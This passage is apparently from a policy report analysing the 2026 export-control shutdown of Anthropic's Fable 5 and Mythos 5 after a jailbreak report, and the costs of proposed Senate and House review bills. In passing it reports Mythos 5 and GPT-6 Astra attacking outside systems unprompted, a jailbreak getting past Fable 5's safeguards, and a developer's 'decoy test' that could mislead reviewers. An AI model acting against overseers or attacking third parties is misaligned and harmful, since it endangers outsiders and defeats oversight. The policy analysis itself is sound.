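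Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Amazon and the government both had the report and could have checked the result, and neither has published a different finding. If Anthropic is right, this jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Officials still had reason to worry about the next jailbreak, because a user who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5.

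### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, but only in part. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for a list of approved organizations and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The list included more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

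On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, so customers waited slightly longer than the 18 days the order lasted. Mythos 5 remained restricted in practice because Anthropic was still working out with the government which other American and foreign partners could have it.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and sends them to Opus 4.8 instead, so some of the disruption to customers continued after the shutdown ended.

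The documented safety gain is therefore a patch for one narrow technique and some promises of cooperation. The order probably made Anthropic produce the patch sooner, but Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the patch and considered both extraordinarily strong. The next serious problem with Mythos 5 came in late July, when it attacked outsiders during AISI's hacking exercises without anyone asking it to. Neither Amazon's report nor the new classifier dealt with that kind of behavior.

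### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic gave no figure for lost revenue when it announced the models' return. At the first section's hypothetical cost of $50 million a day, an 18-day shutdown would cost $900 million. Anthropic lost less than the models would have earned in that time, because many customers could switch to Opus 4.8.

The best-documented harm to a customer is to Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company had built its platform on Anthropic's models and sued the government on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential." A plaintiff seeking an urgent injunction has a strong incentive to describe its losses this way. Still, the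 shutdown took away a tool that Legion's staff were using, which a late launch does not do.

Other customers had compliance work that they had not budgeted for as of June 11. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised them to find every internal tool that might call the models, work out which foreign employees could reach them, reroute the traffic and keep records of these steps. A company might also have to review the replacement model before using it.

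The order was meant to keep a hacking tool from adversaries, but it also took the tool from defenders. For two weeks, Mythos 5's partners couldn't use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Britain's AISI, one of the few outside bodies able to judge how dangerous the models were, lost access in the middle of evaluating them.

The order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using their employer's best models. Rozenshtein points out that it could have kept away some of the people needed to fix the problem. Export law does not treat citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) therefore overstate the effect in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* when they argue that such a rule locks out most engineers at American AI companies. Their reason is that up to 70 percent of technical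 staff at the leading companies were born abroad. The rule most affects people on temporary visas, who are often recent recruits, and a company that can't promise them access to its own models will find it harder to hire them.

Foreign buyers learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. In *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball told Axios that the order showed the government's decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind its own program for selling American AI abroad. The Japanese developer Sakana soon advertised a model as free of export-control risk, and Chinese developers of open-weight models could make the same offer. The number of customers who left is harder to establish, because an advertisement shows only what the seller thinks buyers fear.

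### Was it an export at all?

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its implementing regulations. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately imposes a license requirement, effective immediately and without public comment. The department had never used such a letter on an AI model, though it had used them fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

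Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows a license requirement when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person worldwide. That risk is a weak reason to cut off a lawyer's software developers in Canada.

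The order covered people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports." If an American company shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer who is in California on a work visa, the law treats that as an export to India. But the rule applies only to a *release* of technology or source code, and it is doubtful that using Fable 5 releases either. Anthropic's servers process the user's request and send back an answer, but the model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy, never leave those servers.

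Commerce's past positions count against the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 rule, merely potential access to a technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

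The government has two reasonable replies. The first concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. If enough answers let someone copy the model's abilities, access starts to resemble a transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay responds by analogy that the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

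The second answer is that an individual output could be controlled technology, for example if it contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable, and considers the order's legal framework at least plausible on its face. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help someone build. An order limited to the weights, or to specified kinds of output, would have been much easier to defend legally and would not have forced Anthropic to shut anything down for the public.

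Legion's lawyers also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down tariffs the president had imposed under emergency powers. The argument is stronger against the power Commerce claimed than against the order itself, which restricted two models from one company for 18 days and was fairly minor. Congress has never clearly granted Commerce a very large general power to switch off any American AI service by private letter.

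No court ruled on the shutdown. Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Commerce can therefore try the same thing again. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the president's executive order, S&P Global (2026) reported. The president had signed that order ten days before the shutdown.

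Export law is also a poor fit for the risk. It generally exempts software published without restrictions, as the legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains. Commerce's claimed power would therefore largely miss open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

### Would a scheduled review cost less?

Rasser sees the shutdown as a reason for regulation. He thinks it happened because the government had no settled way to judge a security claim and no measure milder than a ban. He wants Congress to create an independent review agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, with outside evaluators checking the results, and publish written findings.

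For urgent threats, the agency could conduct a 72-hour review and impose a temporary order, which it would then have 30 days to justify in writing. The government would bear the burden of proof, courts could review the outcome, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. Only an acute threat would lead to an emergency order. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and monitoring while the model stayed on sale.

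He gives three reasons why a mandatory review would burden the industry less than the present arrangement. The first is that the review would overlap with developers' own testing, and the testing of Fable 5 supports this. American officials, AISI, private evaluators and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards in the weeks before launch. But GPT-6 Astra's timetable showed that the overlap can shrink from 27 days to 2 if reviewers insist on seeing the finished safeguards.

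His second reason is that companies can plan for a scheduled review and estimate its cost, whereas the cost of an unplanned shutdown has no clear upper limit. He is right about the scheduled review, since a customer who knows that a model will arrive in August doesn't build a product on it in July. But every frontier model would go through review and very few get shut down, so whether review is cheaper depends on how many shutdowns it would prevent.

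The table shows what share of models a review would have to save from an 18-day shutdown to pay for itself, not counting anything else the reviewers find. It uses the invented review costs from the first section. One column prices a day of shutdown at $50 million, the same as a day of launch delay. The other assumes $250 million, because customers lose something they already depend on.

| Scheduled review | Cost per model | Shutdown costs $900 million | Shutdown costs $4.5 billion |
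|---|---|---|---|
| Runs entirely alongside in-house testing | $20 million | 2.2% of models | 0.4% of models |
| Adds 10 days | $520 million | 58% of models | 12% of models |
| Adds 30 days | $1.52 billion | Never pays | 34% of models |

Rasser's second argument therefore depends heavily on his first. If the review fits inside existing testing, preventing one shutdown in every 45 models would cover its cost even at the lower price. If it adds ten days to every launch, it would cover its cost only if the government shut down models far more often than it has so far, or if shutdowns did much more damage to customers than assumed here.

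The review would also have to prevent shutdowns, and more testing alone might not do that. Fable 5 had been through government testing, but Sexton observes that the officials Amazon alerted had not taken part in it. They had a report from a credible company and no agreed way to compare it with what the testers already knew. Rasser's emergency procedure addresses this problem, since staff who had just spent a month with the model could check one specific claim in three days. This part of the proposal would probably have helped most in June, and it depends more on early access to models than on a power to block their release.

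It would not necessarily have shortened the restriction. A temporary order that lasts until a written decision 30 days later could last 12 days longer than the actual shutdown. The improvement would be the requirement to choose a proportionate remedy and give reasons for it.

Rasser's third reason is that a rigorous American review would help sell models abroad. He compares it with FedRAMP, the program under which federal agencies rely on a shared security assessment of cloud services. But FedRAMP helps a government trust its own assessments. A foreign ministry that has just lost access to Fable 5 may worry less about the model's security than about whether Washington will turn it off, and an American certificate doesn't help with that. Rasser recognizes the problem and proposes that allied governments accept one another's evaluations, starting with an existing network of ten members. That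 could reduce duplicate testing, but the time limits and the access to courts would probably do more than the certificate to reassure buyers who fear being cut off.

### Would a gate be used against disfavored companies?

In May, a month before the shutdown, Castro warned that technical decisions inevitably become political once release requires permission. Companies would compete on their standing with regulators as much as on the quality of their models, and investors would have to account for the risk of officials delaying the next product. On this view, the June shutdown was an early example of what a permanent approval requirement would allow.

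In an article written during the shutdown, the Cato Institute based its objection on the rule of law. It argued that people should be able to know the rules that apply to them before they act, that officials should act only where they have clear authority, and that the government should treat like cases alike. By that last standard, if advanced hacking ability was the reason for the order, other companies should have received letters too.

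Londoño, also at Cato, shares the fear of retaliation but considers ad hoc decisions worse than a law passed by Congress, which would require officials to publish their reasoning and let companies appeal. He concludes that Congress should write a narrow statute covering only significant risks, a position closer to Rasser's than their starting points would suggest.

The shutdown confirms part of Castro's warning, because officials stopped a company's product on grounds that outsiders cannot examine. But they did so without a pre-deployment approval requirement, using a law written for other purposes, so refusing to create such a requirement does not protect a disfavored company.

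Rasser goes further, writing that the risk of capture in a statutory agency is "strictly less" than in a system that depends on which executive has which secretary's phone number. That is too confident. The worldwide shutdown was conspicuous. It angered customers and allies within hours, and the government reversed it in 18 days. But an official who wanted to hurt a company through a permanent review could ask for one more test at every release, and hardly anyone would notice. Rasser's deadlines and written findings would make this harder, but only if the model could be released when the agency missed a deadline. Even Sexton admits that giving the decision to the executive branch could invite more interference of the kind seen with Fable 5.

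### What the record shows about motive

Sexton compares Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he says has similar capabilities and which the government left alone. He asks whether a phone call about a GPT-5.5 jailbreak would have led to the same order. He bases the claim of similarity on a comparison of the two models at programming, which is weak evidence about hacking. Anthropic's finding that GPT-5.5 could reproduce what was in Amazon's report is more relevant. But a complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would have exposed the abilities of Mythos 5, while GPT-5.5 had no stronger version behind its filters.

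GPT-5.6 is the closer comparison because officials considered it "Mythos-like." They restricted it too, which weighs against the idea that only Anthropic faced limits. But OpenAI received a request before launch and its partners kept access throughout, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after launch and every user lost access.

There is plenty of evidence that the administration was hostile to Anthropic. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. In late February and early March, he and President Trump had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products, after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record for those earlier measures "slim,"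 and the judge found them illegal and baseless, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). When the court ruled in August, a separate, narrower case about a different rule was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington.

Hegseth did not issue the order, though, and the complaint that prompted it came from one of Anthropic's own investors. If Sacks is right that Anthropic first refused to fix or withdraw the model, officials had a reason to act that was unrelated to the Pentagon. They may also have acted because of a Mythos partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Semafor reported that the government was worried about this partner, and that concern would fit the military-intelligence provision Lutnick cited better than a jailbreak does. The government also settled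 for a new classifier and some promises, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to ruin Anthropic.

Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and referred questions about the analysis to CAISI. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review. The government has not published the evaluation, and the end of Legion's lawsuit removed one chance that a court would order it to. The record shows that officials treated two companies differently without giving public reasons, but not whether their motive was spite, caution or something they knew about a foreign partner.

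A developer can prepare for a technical standard by testing more and for a political one by lobbying, but in June it couldn't tell which it faced. That uncertainty is itself a burden when planning the next release. The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to estimate the effect on Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. Its central forecast for Anthropic's value stayed near $1.1 trillion, but its pessimistic forecast was about $627 billion under the ban and recovered only to about $720 billion after the government lifted it. Even then, FutureSearch expected Anthropic to keep listing export controls among the risks it discloses to investors.

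## Senate bills for a mandatory government review

Conner, Londoño and Rasser want different kinds of review, but all three want Congress to write the rules. Some senators began trying to do so two years before the Fable 5 shutdown. Their bills could delay a model by three weeks to more than nine months, and one sets no time limit.

### The 2024 bill and its 280 days

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models and the hardware used to train them. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, lists biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats as the dangers they had in mind. The framework was meant for models more advanced than any that existed at the time. Romney hoped Congress could act "without hampering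 American innovation," and Moran wanted American companies to keep their edge over the country's adversaries.

That December the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended, but it sets out each step of a federal veto, which makes the overhead fairly easy to estimate.

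The bill would create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It would cover models that are general-purpose or designed for subjects such as biology or hacking, if they take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's 2026 framework. The bill would also require owners to report any data center that can perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At its theoretical maximum, such a center would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

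A developer that wanted to release a covered model would go through these steps:

1. The developer tests the model with an evaluation that the office has designed. It sends the office the results and a written notice that it wants to release the model.
2. The under secretary in charge of the office may start a review. If so, reviewers have 90 days from the date the office accepts the notice.
3. The office has 5 more days to announce the result. If the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, the under secretary may prohibit its release, and must explain why.
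4. The developer may ask for a second review. The office must carry it out within 90 days and has 5 more days to announce the result.
5. The developer may appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

If every step runs to its limit, the total is 90 + 5 + 90 + 5 + 90 = 280 days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the company's best public model for 56 days, a fifth of that time.

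Few models would be delayed the full 280 days. A model that passed the first review would be delayed at most 95 days. Because the bill doesn't require a second review before an appeal, a developer could also skip it and get a final answer in 185 days. But the process could take longer than 280 days, because the bill sets no deadline for accepting a notice and the count leaves out the time a developer needs to run the evaluation and fix whatever the reviewers object to.

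The bill also doesn't say what happens if the office misses a deadline. Section 9 forbids the release of a model that the under secretary has already prohibited. Section 8 requires the developer to evaluate the model and give notice, but sets no waiting period. On a literal reading, a developer could give notice and launch the next day, and the office could then prohibit the model only after people had started using it. The Commerce Secretary could close this gap through the regulations on timing that section 8 allows.

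Most developers would probably wait anyway. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model carries up to 10 years in prison, and no executive would want to risk a trial over whether keeping a model on sale after a ban counts as releasing it. The fine is a much weaker deterrent because it can't exceed $1 million a day, which is 2 percent of the first section's hypothetical $50 million for each day of earlier release. The same text could therefore delay a cautious developer by most of a year but hardly delay a bold one.

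### What the 2024 bill weighs against delay

The sponsors included both sides of the overhead argument in the bill's "sense of Congress," an opening statement of aims with no legal force. It calls on the government to address extreme risks while ensuring that American industry can "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries," and says that new requirements should not keep out new companies.

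These aims shaped which models and risks the bill covers, but they are not criteria for prohibiting a model. The under secretary has to judge only whether the developer has reduced the listed risks enough, not how far ahead foreign rivals are or how much harm a delay would do. The bill doesn't exempt small companies, though most of them can't afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations and so wouldn't be covered.

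The review would be fairly light work for the government because reviewers would score the developer's own test results against a standard rubric, though they could ask for more material. The bill authorizes $50 million for the office, more than three times CAISI's yearly budget, and lets it hire up to 50 people outside the normal federal rules on hiring and pay. That would help with the recruiting problem IFP identified.

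But relying on the developer's results can mislead officials. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's decoy test would have reassured officials who saw nothing else, but AISI's simulations pointed to the opposite conclusion. A government-designed evaluation reduces this problem because the developer can't choose an easy test, but a developer that knows the test in advance can still train for it.

The evaluation also concentrates on misuse by people. The office would compare what someone could do with the model to the bill's baseline, which is a person's ability to create a threat without it. This is a sensible way to measure help with a biological weapon but a poor fit for a model that attacks outside software projects unprompted, as AISI found Astra doing. The under secretary may not require tests for anything beyond the five listed risks, so a general tendency to escape human control would count only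 if it showed up as one of them.

The bill would also impose several costs that are separate from the review. Developers would have to follow federal standards for adversarial testing during training and for protecting the model's weights from theft. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have to check the identity of foreign customers. These rules address dangers that arise before release, and they would cost money even if the office never delayed a model.

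### Testing at the Energy Department

The second proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), covers a broader list of dangers than the first and has no timetable. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Hawley's office presented it in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) as a way to track threats to national security, civil liberties and workers.

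The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program in which expert teams try to break through each model's safeguards. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, weights and training data. Nobody could release a covered model without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

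The bill does not set a standard that a model must meet before release. The department would give each developer a report on the risks it found, but a developer that had cooperated fully could apparently release the model however serious those risks were. In that respect, the bill is less strict than S. 5616.

Its overhead is much harder to predict, though. The bill sets no time limit for tests and doesn't specify whether "participating" means waiting for the test to finish. A developer could hand over everything the department requested and still not know whether it was allowed to launch. It would face the same uncertainty with each new request for data, and a wrong guess would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill also provides no money for the program, which makes long waits more likely.

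The bill could especially burden new companies, because it counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer. A startup that retrained a large open-weight model for legal work, for example, might have to join a classified federal testing program before selling the result. S. 5616 has a similar problem, because it counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer.

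The bill covers a broad range of risks. These include loss of control and "scheming," in which a model deceives the people in charge of it, for instance by hiding what it can do. They also include damage to economic competition and labor markets, which laboratory tests can reveal little about. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes a statement supporting the bill that lists threats to labor markets and civil liberties alongside threats to infrastructure. The bill's definition of loss of control is very loose. It includes any behavior contrary to an operator's instructions, so it would cover a chatbot that ignored an instruction to be brief.

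The program's stated purpose is to collect evidence for Congress, including data on how likely each kind of incident is. Such data would improve estimates of *d* in the first section's formula, though tests couldn't show how often misbehavior would end in catastrophe. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so an unhelpful review would expire by default. This is an advantage over the FDA's rules for soft contact lenses, which took nearly a decade to relax.

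The bill would also give the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The department would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization." Investors may find these provisions more alarming than the testing, because a company planning a model for 2028 couldn't know which measures it would face.

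### Warner's two bills

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed two different review laws, which are easy to confuse.

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), introduced in July, would require a company to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA could then share guidance on security threats, which the company would be free to ignore. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime." It notes that the bill doesn't make release depend on the NSA finishing its tests or specify what happens if they are still running on day 21. Presumably, the company could release the model anyway.

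The bill guarantees the government little more than access to a model. Its text requires companies to provide that access but doesn't require the NSA to test any particular model, although *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the bill as setting up a mandatory testing environment.

The 21-day requirement would probably cause little delay. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its limited release, so it could have met the requirement without delaying that release. The bill would not have let officials order the 13-day staged release that followed, but it would not have stopped them from asking for one.

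The bill would also benefit defenders, because operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could test their own systems against an unreleased model in a secure NSA facility. This is a more orderly version of the partner access in the president's June order, and the choice of participants wouldn't depend on the developer. But three weeks is not long for a small utility to find and repair a weakness. The bill also creates a risk of theft, because it would give one agency copies of every closed model's weights, the most valuable thing each developer owns.

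S. 5061 covers any model that shows, "or could be modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health, regardless of how much computing was used to train it. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop the tests for this. Its members would come from five parts of the government and from outside, including people who work for AI developers. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model that fell below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But a developer may not learn whether a model meets a capability test until it is nearly finished, whereas it can count operations before training starts. King & Spalding warns that the board's tests could also change over time.

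A company that got this wrong would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. Before going to court, the attorney general would have to give it seven days to withdraw the model from the market and give the NSA access. Customers would then probably lose the model for the full 21 days, slightly longer than Fable 5 was gone, which would hurt the company much more than the fine.

The other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and require access to a model 45 days before release, more than twice the notice in S. 5061.

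The table compares the four bills using the first section's invented figures: 20 days of overlapping in-house testing, $50 million per day of delay, $20 million for compliance and $100 billion for a disaster. The last column shows what would have happened if the review period for GPT-6 Astra had started on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI determined that the model might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI actually launched it on September 3.

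| Bill | Wait | Added delay | Cost per model | Cut in probability needed | Astra's launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act | 21 days | 1 day | $70 million | 0.07 points | September 3 |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | 45 days | 25 days | $1.27 billion | 1.27 points | September 21 |
| S. 5616, passed at first review | 95 days | 75 days | $3.77 billion | 3.77 points | November 10 |
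| S. 5616, every step used | 280 days | 260 days | $13.02 billion | 13.02 points | May 14, 2027 |
| S. 2938 | No limit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The figures for S. 5616 assume a developer that waits for the result. They may still be slightly low, because that bill's clock starts only after the developer has finished the required evaluation, which leaves less in-house testing to overlap with the review. The 280-day row applies only to a model that officials had judged dangerous, and if they were right, keeping it off the market is the benefit of the review. The 95-day row should worry supporters more, since it applies to models with nothing wrong with them.

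### One objection on the Senate floor

On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. A single senator's objection blocks such a request, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

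Cruz reportedly objected that the bill gave an agency too much power, and he also objected to its treatment of state laws and the Senate's haste. He wasn't reported as making the usual overhead objections, such as that 45 days was too long or that compliance would cost too much. His objection to the agency's power comes closest, because an agency with wide discretion is hard to plan around, which developers complained about during the GPT-5.6 review. State laws also affect overhead, since a company that has to comply with both federal law and several states' laws pays for compliance more than once. The objection to haste is about how the Senate was passing the bill, and a longer debate could resolve it.

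Warner answered that an AI incident could itself halt innovation. In July, he had said that American leadership in AI "depends on getting this right."

The summer's events partly support him. The training delays that OpenAI imposed on itself after the Hugging Face break-in were considerably longer than the delay S. 5061 would be likely to add to a launch. But a rule requiring access 45 days before release would not have applied to the research model mainly responsible, so the episode is good evidence that incidents slow companies down, but not that Warner's bill would have prevented this one.

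The exchange is also weak evidence of how much support the bill had, because a single objection defeats a request for unanimous consent. Cruz was then negotiating a bill that would let the government block releases, so he did not oppose federal intervention in principle.

### The Cruz and Klobuchar talks

Cruz was working on that bill with John Thune, the Senate's Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

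The negotiators handled delay differently from any earlier bill. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, describes a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models, but federal courts would be involved. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

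These reports don't mention a fixed waiting period. If the final bill had none, most models would launch when their developers chose and only disputed models would be held up, so the average delay could be very small. This arrangement resembles the variant of Anthropic's framework in which the agency has to sue first. But developers would have to guess what a judge would later call reasonable, and the first few cases would be expensive for those involved. A court might also act too late, because an order can't bring back model weights that a developer published before the ruling.

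Stan (2026) adds in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws. Developers would then have fewer state rules to follow, which would offset some of the work created by the new federal duty. The override would also replace existing protections, possibly including parts of California's SB 53, with a federal standard that no court has yet interpreted.

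A day after reporting that the bill had momentum, Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators were divided over how far the bill should go, though it remained the most likely route to a law that year.

The Senate bills had unusual public attention. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone within the decade, and that AI stocks fell worldwide after heads of leading companies called for slower development. Hawley and Blumenthal used this attention to demand a vote on their own bill. In a letter to congressional leaders, they cited the summer's break-ins and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan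 moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In the House, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte were promoting the Frontier Act, which the next section discusses.

Opponents made the overhead objection most directly outside the Senate chamber. Solender reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned Congress to "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. President Trump went further, calling the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and writing that strong regulation would drive the industry "into oblivion and bankruptcy." Neither man said which bill he meant or how much delay he expected. The objection is hard to apply to S. 5061, which would add about a day to a typical launch, but it has more force against S. 2938, whose delays nobody can estimate.

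Trump's opposition mattered more than the quality of the argument, because Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was elusive while he opposed regulation. By September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone.

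On September 29, the day of Warner's request, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if nothing passes in those weeks, Warner, Hawley and Blumenthal will have to start again in 2027.

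### What the cheaper designs give up

The bills reduce overhead in several ways, and each leaves some danger uncovered.

A deadline limits delay only if the law specifies what happens when the reviewer misses it. S. 5061 in effect lets the company launch, so an overworked NSA would let some models through unexamined. A law that made the company wait would avoid this, but it could produce the queue described earlier if the reviewer were as short of staff as CAISI. Short deadlines also favor quick tests, which may underestimate what a model can do.

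A high computing threshold exempts nearly every startup and lets developers know in advance whether the rule covers them. But it measures the computing used to train a model, not the harm the model can do. If engineers find a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, a model that needed 5 × 10²⁶ operations will need only 5 × 10²⁵ and will not be reviewed. Both bills that use the threshold would be slow to adjust it. Under S. 5616, the Commerce Secretary would recommend changes at least every two years, and under S. 2938, Congress would have to approve any new definition.

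Limiting a review to a few risks makes it shorter and leaves officials less room to invent reasons to delay a company they dislike. S. 5616 does this best, but its list of risks dates from 2024, when the main fear was that a person would use a model as a weapon. Two years later, the worst incidents involved models that acted on their own. A better list would probably add loss of control, defined much more narrowly than in S. 2938, and leave labor markets to other laws.

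Giving the government early access but no veto avoids the most political trouble while keeping some of the benefit. Officials get a warning and defenders get a head start, which the government lacked when Mythos appeared. But the government can't stop a developer that reads the NSA's guidance and launches anyway, which matters far more with the least careful company than with a careful one.

The added cost of S. 5616 comes from the length of its review rather than from its veto. In the table, the 95-day review costs $3.7 billion more per model than 21 days of access because it lasts 74 days longer. To justify that difference, it would have to lower the probability of a $100 billion disaster by a further 3.7 percentage points. Suppose Congress instead added a veto to the 21-day window, and officials wrongly blocked one model in fifty for 60 days. The average added delay would be 1.2 days,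 or $60 million a model, and the veto would justify its cost if it cut the probability by 0.06 points. That average spreads the loss over all fifty models, but the company that officials had wrongly blocked would lose $3 billion by itself. It would badly need the quick access to a court that the Cruz and Klobuchar draft seemed to provide and S. 5616 leaves out.

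## Private auditors in place of government approval

The Senate bills would slow releases by requiring developers to give a government office the model, or notice of it, a set number of days before launch. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have instead proposed that licensed private auditors examine the largest developers year-round. Companies could release models without a waiting period, and the Commerce Secretary could switch off a model in an emergency.

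### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan began in June 2026 with a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft in four parts, only the first of which dealt with governing frontier models. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours.

On July 23 the two members introduced a much shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It leaves out the whistleblower protections listed in the contents of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It also leaves out the budget of at least $100 million a year for CAISI that, according to Sexton, the draft had called for. In September, LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in committee.

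The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below. A company has to meet both financial tests, which cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report serious incidents |
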